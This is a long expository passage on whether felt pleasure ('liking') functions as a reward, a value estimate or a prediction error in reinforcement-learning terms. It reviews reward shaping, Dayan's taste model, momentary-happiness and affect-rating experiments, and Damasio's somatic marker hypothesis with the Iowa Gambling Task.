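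Giving a learner extra rewards for promising signs is risky, because it may pursue the signs instead of the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found this in 1998 when they trained a simulated cyclist and rewarded it for moving towards its destination. It learned to ride in circles, since it gained reward whenever it headed the right way and lost nothing when it turned back. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe method, potential-based shaping. The designer first gives each situation *s* a number Φ(s), pronounced "phi", which is a guess at how good the situation is. Each time the learner moves from *s* to the next situation *s′*, it receives its ordinary reward plus an extra amount:

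added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A learner gains when it enters a more promising situation and pays when it leaves for a less promising one. The cyclist would lose as much by turning away as it had gained by turning towards its destination. To see that this is safe in general, suppose that a learner passes through situations s₀, s₁ and s₂ and then stops. Its added rewards, discounted in the usual way, are:

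[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(end) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel, leaving γ³Φ(end) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is 0 at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on where the learner starts, so it adds the same amount to every policy's total and can't change which policy is best. That is true even if the guesses are badly wrong, although bad guesses can slow learning.

In Dayan's model, the pleasure of a taste is the added reward. Suppose γ = 1 and an animal can eat one of three foods. Sugar is sweet and provides nourishment worth 4. An artificial sweetener is equally sweet but provides no nourishment. Plain grain isn't sweet but provides nourishment worth 6. A sweet taste raises Φ from 0 to 4, and Φ returns to 0 when digestion ends.

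| | Sugar | Sweetener | Plain grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added reward on tasting | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Nourishment | +4 | 0 | +6 |
| Added reward when digestion ends | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The totals equal the nourishment from each food, so the best choice is still the grain. But an animal that has only just tasted the foods has received 4 from the sugar, 4 from the sweetener and nothing from the grain, so at first it will prefer the sweet ones. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan, which the sugar's nourishment repays. The sweetener provides no nourishment, so the animal loses the 4 it gained.

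Temporal-difference learning gradually takes this loss into account. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of eating the sweetener is 2 after the first and second meals, then falls to 1.5 after the third, 1 after the fourth and about 0.04 after the tenth. The value of the situation just after tasting settles at −4 as the animal learns to expect the loss of 4. The taste is still worth +4, but the expected loss cancels it, so the sweetener is no longer worth eating.

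Dayan simulated three similar flavours and found the same pattern. The sweet flavour without nourishment quickly gained value and then lost it all, while the nourishing flavour without sweetness gained value slowly but ended with the highest value. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested this exact combination, so the result remains a prediction. In another simulation, food appeared on 30% of trials and nourishment arrived several steps later. The simulated animal learned the value of its starting point much faster when sweetness gave it an accurate early estimate.

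Experiments that separate taste from digestion support parts of the model. In one method, an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers a different liquid to its stomach. Dayan concludes from such studies that the gut's response, more than taste, determines how much animals consume. Researchers have also found that sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, releases as much dopamine as sugar does in one part of the rodent striatum. That fits the idea that a pleasant taste provides an early learning signal, even though changing dopamine doesn't change the pleasure.

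Real animals probably correct the early estimate less exactly than the model does. The brain would have to retain the estimate until the gut had processed the food, and remember which food had produced it. When researchers gave animals nourishing and non-nourishing pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often failed to connect the right pellet with its effects. An animal that applies the correction to the wrong food could go on overvaluing a sweetener for a long time.

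### What this means for the two roles of affect

Sotala treats affect as both reward and a stored estimate of reward, but this account lacks a rule to stop a pleasant thought from raising its own value. Dayan's model could supply one. Suppose thinking of an old friend raises Φ by 4, and Φ falls by 4 when the thought ends. The added rewards cancel, so daydreaming about the friend a hundred times would not raise the friend's value. Dayan does not apply the model to thoughts, but the mathematics would be the same.

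The model also gives a precise meaning to Sotala's claim that affect encodes value "at least partially". An animal's full estimate of a situation's value is V(s) + Φ(s), where Φ is the early guess and V is the learned correction. Just after the animal tastes the familiar sweetener, Φ is 4 and V is −4, so the full estimate is 0. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a learner with potential-based shaping behaves the same as one that gets no added rewards but starts with Φ as its value estimate. In that sense, "liking" reflects the value function that an animal has before it learns anything about the food.

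This supports the thesis less than it might seem to. The pleasure corresponds to the change in Φ when the animal tastes the food. The estimate stays at 4 throughout digestion, but the added reward is 0 until the end. So "liking" in this model behaves like a momentary reward, while the estimate behind it behaves like a value. Someone who studied only the pleasure would also miss the correction and conclude that the animal valued the sweetener as much as sugar.

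Learning can change pleasure too. Animals that fall ill after eating a food often come to find its taste disgusting, even when the food was not the cause. Dayan's simulations keep Φ fixed, but the mathematics allows it to change occasionally. According to Dayan, learning about a food's nourishment, and so its long-run worth, has a small effect on pleasure compared with its effect on "wanting". Researchers once expected this learning to work entirely by making the food's taste more or less pleasant.

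### Which signal is closer to a value function

"Wanting" better meets the requirements for a value function. It changed with the rats' need for salt before they had any new experience of salt, and it responds strongly to food's long-run effects on the body. Most importantly, it passes the causal test, since amphetamine changed how hard rats worked for sugar by changing "wanting" alone. The one advantage of "liking" is that it extends easily to new cases. An animal likes the sweet taste of an unfamiliar food before it has learned anything about the food's effects. The rats didn't have to choose between salt and sugar in either salt experiment, so the experiments don't show whether "wanting" or "liking" puts different goods on a common scale.

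"Wanting" is not a pure value function either. A value function may be inaccurate because the learner has had misleading experiences, but in Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction, the drug alters the dopamine system and so increases the response to a cue, whatever the person has learned to expect. "Wanting" may therefore be a learned value that the brain amplifies or reverses according to its current state. This adjustment is useful when the body needs salt, but it becomes harmful when a drug has altered the system that produces it.

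If affect means only "liking", the thesis can no longer include the claim that affect is the value that directly drives choice. Pleasure could still supply an early estimate of value and help train the signal that does drive choice, as a critic trains an actor. But much of that estimate would have to be inherited, which fits poorly with Sotala's view that people's values come from their own histories of reward. The rats' rush to the salt lever would also no longer count as evidence for the thesis, and only the weaker facial reactions that followed would.

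The thesis could instead include "wanting" in affect, or replace pleasure with a motivational signal, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later did. It would then describe more accurately what moves people to act. But Sotala chose "liking" to exclude compulsions. On the broader definition, a smoker's craving for a cigarette would be one of the smoker's values, even if the smoker took no pleasure in smoking and wished the craving would stop.

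## What people feel while they learn: does affect follow reward, value or surprise?

Researchers in the salt experiments had to rely on rats' faces and movements because rats can't report their feelings. People can rate how they feel after every choice and every result, and psychologists have used these ratings to work out which quantity in reinforcement learning a feeling follows. If the identification thesis is right, the feeling a thing evokes should follow the reward a person has learned to expect from it.

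### Two people who each win 5

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose one of two envelopes and find 5 in it. Ana expected nothing and Ben expected 10. Each then learns that the other envelope held 8. Let r be the amount received, V the amount expected and r′ the amount in the other envelope. Four hypotheses about affect then give different predictions:

| Affect follows… | Formula | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
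| reward | r | 5 | 5 |
| value (before opening) | V | 0 | 10 |
| prediction error | r − V | 5 | −5 |
| comparison with what might have been | r − r′ | −3 | −3 |

If feelings follow reward, Ana and Ben are equally pleased. If feelings follow prediction error, Ana is pleased and Ben is disappointed. If the last hypothesis, which psychologists call counterfactual comparison, is right, both regret their choice equally, whatever they had expected. If feelings follow value, Ben feels better than Ana earlier, when each of them looks at the unopened envelope.

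It also predicts how Ana and Ben will feel about the next game. With a learning rate of 0.5, Ana's expectation rises from 0 to 2.5 and Ben's falls from 10 to 7.5. Ana felt better than Ben when they opened the envelopes, but Ben should feel better than Ana about playing again. Affect could therefore follow prediction error when a result arrives and value when a person thinks about an option. To interpret a rating, we need to know when the person gave it and what it was about.

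### A formula for passing happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, participants moved a marker along a line to show how happy they were at that moment. This formula fitted their ratings best:

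Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ λᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ λᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ λᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

CRⱼ is the certain amount, if the person took it on trial *j*. If they gambled instead, EVⱼ is the gamble's average payoff and RPEⱼ is the prediction error when they saw the result. Σ sums these quantities over all trials so far. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each one affects happiness, and w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of a pound won just now.

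All three weights were positive, and the formula explained an average of 47% of the variation in each person's ratings. Participants turned £20 into an average of £28.51, yet they were no happier at the end than at the start. Two smaller laboratory experiments and a phone game with 18,420 players gave the same pattern of weights.

Expectations enter the formula twice, because the prediction error is the result minus the expected value. Putting the two terms together gives:

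w₂EV + w₃(r − EV) = w₃r + (w₂ − w₃)EV

In the experiments, w₂ was smaller than w₃, so high expectations reduced happiness once the result was known. With w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 1, for example, Ben scores 5 and Ana 0 before they open their envelopes, and the scores swap afterwards. In an example from Rutledge and colleagues, getting nothing from a gamble makes people less happy if they could have won £2 and happier if they could have lost £2.

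In one of the laboratory experiments, the researchers hid the results of about half the gambles. Choosing a gamble with a good average payoff made people happier even when they never learned the result. This feeling seems to follow value, but temporal-difference learning could also explain it as a response to surprise. A person who takes a good gamble expects more than they did a moment earlier, and this rise in expectation is itself a prediction error. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* defends a theory of this kind, in which emotions arise when a stored value needs updating, so expectations and outcomes alone would not trigger them.

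### When the size of a prize affects choice more than mood

In most of these tasks, the same surprise matters for both winning and learning. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the two. In the experiment, 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn if it won, which changed at random from race to race. Participants had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In one version the better car won 80% of the time throughout, and in the other the two cars swapped roles every 20 races.

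If someone thinks a car has a 30% chance of winning and it wins, the probability prediction error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whatever the size of the prize. Only this error helps the person learn about the cars. The reward prediction error also depends on the size of the prize, which doesn't help predict future races. Happiness followed the probability error more closely than the reward error. In the stable version, a formula with only the probability error explained 50% of the variation in happiness, compared with 38% for one with only the reward error. When the cars swapped roles, the figures were 44% and 39%.

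Participants' bets, however, depended about equally on a car's chance of winning and the size of its prize. Prize size therefore influenced people's choices but had little effect on their mood. If momentary happiness were the value people use to choose, it should have reflected both the chance of winning and the prize size.

This doesn't show that learning itself makes people happy. A formula that counted only recent wins and losses did nearly as well as the best alternative in the stable version, and slightly better in the changing one. People may simply have enjoyed winning races. They received £10 for taking part and played for points, so a larger prize may not have meant much to them. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, recent rewards did predict happiness, but explained only 26% of the variation.

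All these experiments asked how happy people were, not how they felt about a particular gamble or car. The answers describe a mood, whereas the identification thesis is about concept affect. Given the forgetting factor, most of a win's effect on mood disappears within five trials, but a learned value for an option should last while a person does something else. In the car races, participants learned about three times as fast when the cars swapped roles, with an average learning rate of 0.47 instead of 0.16. The forgetting factor for happiness barely changed, so mood and the values behind the bets evidently followed different rules.

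### Separating three influences on a feeling

All the hypotheses about results predict that winning more feels better, so a correlation between winnings and feelings doesn't show which is right. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell them apart in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*. In their experiments, participants repeatedly chose between two symbols that won or lost them money, and rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.

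The first study had 79 students after the researchers excluded 22 for poor data. Results ranged from a loss of $5 to a gain of $5, and participants saw what both symbols paid. They rated their general feeling after a third of their choices and after a third of the results. The second study had 120 adults after 71 exclusions. Each symbol either won or lost $2, and its chance of winning drifted over time. This time, the researchers asked participants directly how the chosen symbol or the result made them feel.

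Parr and colleagues first estimated how much the ratings depended on each quantity, such as the money received and the money expected. They then looked for the mixture of theories that would best produce this pattern. Suppose that each extra dollar received raises a rating by 3 points, while each extra dollar expected lowers it by 1. The reward theory predicts an effect of money received and no effect of expectation, or (1, 0). The prediction error theory predicts equal and opposite effects, or (1, −1). The observed pattern is a mixture of the two:

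(3, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, −1)

The researchers measure the size of a pattern by adding up its numbers, ignoring their signs. The whole pattern has size 4 and each theory contributes 2, so each accounts for half. The real analysis used seven effects, including the effect of what the other symbol paid. The table shows each theory's contribution as a fraction of the whole, with the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true fraction, according to the model.

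| Theory | Study 1: general feeling | Study 2: feeling about the symbol or result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.33) | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.80) |
| Prediction error | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.62) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| Counterfactual comparison | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.44) | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.18) |

Reward, value and surprise all helped explain affect in both studies, but in very different proportions. Parr and colleagues had expected reward to matter more in the second study, because asking how a result made people feel draws attention to the result. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the wording of the question may not fully explain the difference. Even so, an experimenter who asks only one kind of question could easily conclude that affect is nearly all surprise or nearly all reward.

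Dopamine recordings from the investment game that Kishida and Sands review agree with the finding that comparisons matter. When people bet only a small part of their money, the amount they could have won or lost with a larger bet reversed the usual dopamine response to a prediction error.

The number of theories needed depends partly on how the researchers define them. In their definition of the prediction error theory, reward and expectation must have exactly equal and opposite effects. A single process that subtracted only a third of the expected amount would also produce the pattern (3, −1), but the researchers' method would classify it as a mixture of two theories. The studies are fairly convincing evidence that none of the three simple formulas is enough, but weaker evidence that three separate processes produce the feeling.

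### Feelings about a symbol before the result

The identification thesis concerns how people felt about a symbol after choosing it but before seeing what it paid. Parr and colleagues include the effect of expected reward at this point in their reward theory, which covers both the reward a thing brings and the reward it predicts. But here people's feelings followed a learned value.

People felt better about symbols from which they had learned to expect more money, as the thesis predicts. This effect accounted for 0.16 of the overall pattern in the first study (range 0.01 to 0.28) and 0.38 in the second (0.30 to 0.47), where participants rated their feeling about the symbol itself. If the good feeling were a prediction error, meaning surprise at having a good symbol, it would also depend on what people expected from that part of the task as a whole. Neither study found clear evidence that it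 did, which counts against that explanation.

This is better evidence for the thesis than the surveys about nuclear power, because the symbols had no earlier meaning and the researchers could estimate what each person had learned about them. But the participant had just seen and chosen the symbol, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking of it the next day would have evoked the same feeling. The correlation would also be the same if the feeling were only a readout of a value stored elsewhere.

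### Whether feelings affect later choices

Parr and colleagues also tested whether people return to options that made them feel good, over and above those that paid well. Their model gives each symbol two running averages. The reward association, Q, is an average of the money the symbol has paid. The affect association, A, is an average of the feelings that followed its results:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

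A ← A + α(f − A)

Here *f* is the model's estimate of how good or bad the person felt about the result. For each average, the difference between two symbols' values helps predict which symbol the person will choose.

In the first two studies, both averages predicted choices. But feelings depended largely on money, so the affect association might only have corrected errors in the model's estimate of what people had learned about money. A third study, with 323 students after 98 exclusions, separated the two. Each trial began by showing either a gain or a loss of $2. The participant then chose a symbol. Half the time they received the amount shown, whatever they had chosen, and half the time they received the symbol's own result, which was a loss of 5 cents, nothing or a gain of 5 cents.

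Suppose a symbol pays 5 cents when the box shows a gain of $2. The participant had an even chance of getting the $2, so they expected about $1 and got 95 cents less. If the box shows a loss of $2, they expected to lose about $1, so the same 5 cents is $1.05 better than they expected. The symbol is worth the same in both cases, but people should feel worse about its result when the box shows a gain.

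They did, and they were then less likely to choose the symbol again. The effect was small, with a coefficient of −0.13 for the average box amount accompanying a symbol's results. A learner that tracked only what each symbol paid would have ignored the box. When Parr and colleagues simulated participants with no affect association, the simulated choices did not show the effect.

| Effect on choice | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
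|---|---|---|---|
| Reward association | 0.71 | 1.59 | 0.29 |
| Affect association | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

These coefficients share a scale within each study. In the third study, the odds of choosing a symbol were about 1.7 times as high if it led the other by one standard deviation in affect association, and about 1.3 times as high if it had the same lead in reward association. Parr and colleagues accept that their studies can't establish the relative importance of affect and reward. In the first two studies, the symbols differed in what they paid, which favoured the reward association. In the third, every symbol had the same chance of each result, although participants didn't know this, so any difference in past payments was due to luck. Parr and colleagues add that small sums in an online task probably produced weak and simple feelings, and that one scale of pleasantness can't distinguish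 sadness from frustration.

Past payments helped predict people's choices even after the model had taken their feelings into account. This is also a difficulty for theories such as Amitai Shenhav's, in which people choose whatever will make their affect most pleasant. If people chose only on that basis, payments should have added nothing to the prediction. Simulations suggested that noise in the estimates of feeling didn't explain the result.

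### What the affect association measures

Each of these running averages is a stored value, but the affect association is built from momentary feelings about results. Those feelings act as rewards, training the value that a person later uses to choose. The thesis also claims that the person feels the stored value itself when considering the symbol. Parr and colleagues did not test whether ratings of a symbol made before its result predicted later choices better than its reward association did.

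Average surprise alone would be a poor guide to choice. Suppose one symbol always pays 10 and another always pays 2. Once a person has learned this, neither produces a prediction error, so the average surprise for both falls towards 0 and the person has no reason to prefer the better one. If the feeling is half reward and half prediction error, the averages settle at 5 and 1 instead. The mixture that Parr and colleagues found could therefore guide choices sensibly, although it would still lead people to undervalue an option they tried in good times. They give the example of an investor who earns the same modest return from one stock during a boom and from another during a slump. The investor is likely to feel worse about the boom stock, and so to avoid it later.

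A sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that feelings influenced choices. The brain might judge each payment by comparing it with the amount in the box, then use that judgement to produce both the rating and the next choice. Parr and colleagues reply that a judgement which determines how someone feels is an appraisal, and that appraisals are part of affective responses. On this view, affect may carry out the calculation of value rather than be a by-product of it.

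That reply depends on defining affect broadly enough to include the calculation behind a feeling, so that a choice based on the calculation counts as a choice based on affect. But the identification thesis is about felt pleasantness, and the reply leaves open whether the feeling itself influences the choice.

The affect association uses feelings that the model estimates, largely from amounts of money. Another of the researchers' tests helps a little with this problem by using the part of each rating that the model could not explain, which was unrelated to what the symbols had paid. People also preferred symbols whose results they had rated higher than the model predicted (coefficient 0.11). The unexplained part may reflect real feelings that influenced choice, but it could also reflect some other judgement that the model left out.

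### Expected and experienced feelings

Most researchers in this area start with money and calculate what people should have expected. Vollberg and Sander (2024), in *Hidden Reward*, argue for also asking people directly what they expect to feel and what they then feel. The difference between the experienced and the expected feeling is an affective prediction error. The same sum can be worth different amounts to different people, and reports of feelings might reveal that worth, which researchers can't observe. Vollberg and Sander also urge researchers to test whether ideas from reinforcement learning apply to feelings before adopting them.

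In 2021, Joseph Heffner and colleagues used this measure in a game where a partner offers a player money and the player can punish a poor offer. According to *How do emotions and reward guide social decisions?*, the difference between how players felt and how they had expected to feel predicted punishment better than the difference between the money they were offered and the money they had expected. People seemed to punish because an offer felt worse than they had expected.

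An affective prediction error is the difference between how someone feels and how they expected to feel, so it can predict behaviour merely because one of those two feelings does. Suppose two players both rate their feeling about an offer as 3 out of 10, but one had expected to feel 8 and the other 3. Their affective prediction errors are −5 and 0. The first player should punish more often if the error drives punishment, but both should punish equally often if only the experienced feeling matters. Vollberg and Cikara reanalysed the data and found that how people felt after an offer predicted their behaviour better than the affective prediction error did.

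Expectations are still relevant. In *Emotion and prediction errors*, Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues point out that what people feel may already include surprise, since a disappointed person feels worse. The first study by Parr and colleagues supports this, because surprise accounted for about half of the pattern in people's general feelings. If so, subtracting the expected feeling from a person's rating of how they feel would count the disappointment twice.

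In *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people played a social game, and found different signals for the two kinds of error. Vollberg and colleagues note that one of these signals followed the size of the emotion prediction error but not its direction. A pleasant surprise and an equally large unpleasant one would produce the same response. Such a signal could mark an event as important, but it can't be a value, because a value must indicate whether to seek the event or avoid it.

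People also differ in which prediction errors they respond to. *Prosocial emotions predict individual differences in economic decision-making during ultimatum game* sorted players by their patterns of emotion during a similar game. The decisions of one group of 115 people followed affective prediction errors but not monetary ones, while another group responded to monetary errors. Averaging over all the players would hide this difference. The second group would be hard to explain if every brain used affect as its value function, unless the players' ratings failed to capture what they felt.

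### Learning to predict one's feelings

If people choose by how they expect to feel, they should get better at predicting their feelings with experience. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025) tested this by reanalysing data from 4,607 people and running four experiments with 1,806 more. Affective prediction errors shrank over time, as errors do in ordinary reinforcement learning. The errors grew again when the researchers forced people to change their choices, so participants were not just repeating their predictions when asked how they felt. Their learning also carried over from a task about stealing money to one about giving it, and from ratings of pride or guilt to ratings of pleasantness.

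But the improvement depended on reporting feelings. People who had already done the task without rating how they felt did not show the same decrease in errors. Affective prediction errors were often associated with people's social choices, but the decrease in these errors was not.

This result fits poorly with the idea that the brain uses expected feelings as values. A value function should improve with experience whether or not anyone asks about it, and the better estimates should affect choices. The result doesn't refute the thesis, because concept affect is what someone feels now when they think of a thing, not a forecast of what they will feel later. Someone may feel uneasy about stealing long before they can say how guilty they would feel afterwards. But the result does raise a concern about the method of the third study by Parr and colleagues, in which participants rated their feelings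 after every trial. Giving these ratings may have led them to consult feelings they would otherwise have ignored.

### Changing the feeling and leaving the money alone

To tell whether affect is a readout of value or a store of it, researchers must change how people feel about an option, as in the example of the walker and the street. They must do this without teaching people anything new about the reward it brings or prompting them to consult the feeling.

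In *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding* (Brown, 2026), fifty-six people chose between three options whose worth drifted over time. Each option's result consistently appeared with one kind of image: pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. The images changed how strongly brain activity followed the prediction error, but had little effect on what people chose. If pleasant feelings automatically added to an option's value, people should have preferred the option with the pleasant images. The result counts against a simple version of the thesis, though the images may have evoked only weak feelings, or people may have attributed those feelings to the images rather than the options.

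Drugs can alter feelings more directly. Blain and Rutledge mention an experiment in which raising people's dopamine made small rewards produce about as much happiness as larger ones. But dopamine also affects "wanting", so if the drug changed people's choices, the extra happiness might not be the cause. It would be more useful to teach everyone what the symbols pay, then have half the participants practise thinking about one symbol in a way that makes it feel more pleasant. Some people in each half would never rate their feelings. If those who had practised chose the symbol more often but still gave the same estimate of what it pays, that would be evidence that the feeling itself affects choice.

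## Patients who lose feeling and decide badly

Brain damage can change a person's feelings far more than pictures on a screen can. If affect is the value that people use to choose, someone who loses most of their feelings should choose badly, even if their memory and reasoning are intact. The neurologist Antonio Damasio describes such a patient, whom he calls Elliot, in *Descartes' Error* (1994).

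Elliot was a successful businessman in his thirties when a benign tumour grew to the size of a small orange and crushed part of his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it along with the damaged tissue. The worst damage was to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. He still scored average or better on every part of a standard intelligence test and easily passed a card-sorting test that most patients with frontal damage fail.

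At work, however, he could no longer keep to a schedule. He might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job and then several others. Against his friends' warnings, he put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He also divorced twice.

Damasio at first studied Elliot's intellect and overlooked his emotions. Over many hours of conversation, he noticed that Elliot described the ruin of his life without showing distress. Elliot rarely got angry, and when he did, the anger passed at once. After looking at pictures of burning houses and gory accidents, he told the researchers that subjects that had once moved him no longer caused any reaction, good or bad.

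Elliot still knew how people ought to behave. He could think of ways to handle awkward social situations and predict their consequences as well as healthy people could. His reasoning about ethical dilemmas was also normal, although patients with similar damage judge some moral cases unusually. But after listing many workable options in one session, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio suspected that Elliot's lack of feeling kept him from giving different values to different options.

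That is close to saying that Elliot had lost his value function. But Damasio calls the link between flawed reasoning and impaired feeling a correlation, which suggested a hypothesis to him. He found the same combination in all twelve patients with this kind of damage whom he had studied. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review similar cases, including patients whose personalities had come to resemble those of psychopaths, a condition doctors called "pseudopsychopathy" in 1975.

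### Bodily signals that mark options

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes how it would work. Suppose someone makes a bad investment and feels sick when the money disappears. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex learns to link that kind of investment with that bodily state, and triggers the state again when the person considers a similar investment. Either the body changes and the brain senses it, or the brain's body-sensing areas act as if the body had changed.

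The bodily state then marks the investment as bad, so the person can reject it quickly and reason about the options that remain. Without such markers, Damasio writes, options become "virtually equalized", and the person must compare them all by logic, which is slow and prone to error.

Another of Damasio's patients spent almost half an hour comparing two possible dates for his next appointment, considering his other engagements and even the likely weather. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he simply agreed. The two dates were probably about equally good, so even a perfect value function would hardly have favoured one over the other. The patient seems to have lacked a sense that further comparison was a waste of time. The day before, his calm had helped him on an icy road. He saw the driver ahead panic, brake and skid into a ditch, then drove steadily over the same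 ice.

Somatic markers resemble concept affect because both reflect past outcomes and arise when a person thinks of an option. But Damasio says that markers can also influence choices without the person feeling anything, so his hypothesis could be true even if felt pleasantness never affected a decision. On his account, the brain permanently stores the link between a situation and a bodily state, and recreates the state when needed. The person sometimes experiences this state consciously, as a feeling.

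### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot's problems were obvious in daily life but didn't show up on existing tests. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game that could measure them. Players receive $2,000 in play money and choose one card at a time from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a fine. Players don't know the fines in advance, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

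| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Total fines per ten cards | $1,250 | $1,250 | $250 | $250 |
| Number of fines | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Net result per ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

The researchers tested seven patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage to other parts of the brain, and 44 healthy people. One of the ventromedial patients was E.V.R., evidently the man Damasio calls Elliot. The healthy people and the patients with other damage gradually moved to decks C and D. The ventromedial patients kept preferring A and B, although they lost all their money and had to borrow more. E.V.R. did no better when he played again over the following months, whereas healthy players improved. He wanted to win, and by the end he knew which decks were bad.

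The patients might have been greedy for large wins or indifferent to fines. To test this, Bechara and colleagues reversed the game so that every card cost money and rewards came only occasionally. Immediate costs now influenced the patients more than later rewards did. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly in response to something emotional. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to sudden noises but not at all to disturbing pictures, even though they could describe what was horrible about them. During the card game, healthy players began to respond in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients did not, although they responded normally when they lost money.

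This pattern fits the identification thesis well. The patients' bodies reacted to a loss, which is a negative reward, but not to the prospect of a loss, which a value function represents. However, skin conductance is a poor measure of valence, because it rises when people look at either sexually explicit or horrifying pictures.

### What players know about the decks

In the later *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues stopped the game at intervals and asked players what they knew about it and how they felt. They reported that healthy people began to sweat ahead of risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, before they knew which decks were good. If so, an unconscious signal was apparently guiding them.

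Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such broad questions had missed much of what players knew. They asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the one they would pick if they had to stick with it for the rest of the game. At every stage, most players could identify a deck that had done well for them so far. More players knew this than acted on it, and almost everyone who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland concluded that conscious knowledge was enough to explain good play. They also point out that the original evidence that players chose well before they knew anything was not statistically significant.

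Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) reply in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that markers matter whether or not people are conscious of the facts. Several patients had worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, and showed no skin response beforehand. If knowledge alone caused the response, these patients should have had it too.

This is a good reply to the claim that knowledge is enough, but it doesn't establish that the missing bodily response caused the bad choices. According to Damasio, the ventromedial region is the only known part of the frontal lobes that connects to the centres controlling such responses. Damage there could stop a patient's knowledge from producing a skin response and, by a different route, from affecting the choice.

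### A bad deck that starts well

The order of the cards causes another problem. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the wins and fines card by card. Deck B's only fine in the first ten cards comes on the ninth. A player who draws eight cards from deck B wins $800, compared with $400 from deck D. Players therefore learn that a bad deck is good and must later reverse what they learned.

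Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2003 that patients with ventromedial damage have difficulty with reversals much simpler than the one in the card game. In 2005, they reported that such patients played the game about as well as healthy people when the cards were rearranged so that the bad decks no longer started well. On this evidence, the patients' main problem in the game is updating what they have learned.

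Bechara and colleagues answer that some patients who can handle simple reversals still fail the card game, and that many pass the card-sorting test, which also requires abandoning a rule that used to work. They add that the signal a person needs to stop an old response is itself a somatic marker. This argument makes the hypothesis hard to test, because any failure to change course can then count as a missing marker.

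Julie Stout used a mathematical model to analyse how patients chose, and found that their choices depended mostly on the latest result. In reinforcement learning terms, the patients had a very high learning rate. Suppose a player values deck B at 100 and then draws the card with the $1,250 fine, for a net result of −1,150. With a learning rate of 0.1, the deck's value falls to −25, and a win on the next card raises it only to −12.5. With a learning rate of 1, the value falls to −1,150 but returns to 100 after one win.

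The second player would avoid the deck after the fine, but after one more try would like it as much as before. Ventromedial patients similarly leave a deck after a large loss and soon come back. The model describes a fault in how they learn values, without referring to feelings.

### Losing feelings and value estimates together

The biggest difficulty is that the same part of the brain also seems to carry estimates of value, as in Cortese and colleagues' experiments on abstraction. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* cites brain scans of people playing the card game that showed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with that part and appears to signal expected rewards and punishments.

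At least three explanations fit Elliot's case. Feelings may be the brain's values, in which case he lost both at once. They may be only a readout of values that the damaged region calculates. Or the damage may have destroyed two separate systems that lie close together.

Elliot's damage was also too extensive to isolate one function, because it destroyed the core of his right frontal lobe as well as the ventromedial region. Damasio himself considered that Elliot might have a subtle problem with working memory, which would keep him from holding options in mind long enough to choose.

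The case still counts slightly in favour of the thesis. If Elliot had lost his feelings and gone on choosing well, that would have been strong evidence that people don't need affect to make decisions. He also had trouble with work he had done successfully for years. If affect were only a critic that trains new habits, we would expect his old habits to last longer, although managing a working day probably involves more than habit.

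A better test would be a patient who had lost feelings through brain damage that spared the regions that estimate value. Damasio reports that damage to the right somatosensory cortex, which helps the brain sense the body, can impair emotion and decisions. But these patients also have serious problems such as paralysis, so their bad decisions are hard to attribute to the loss of feeling alone.

### Sutskever's version of the case

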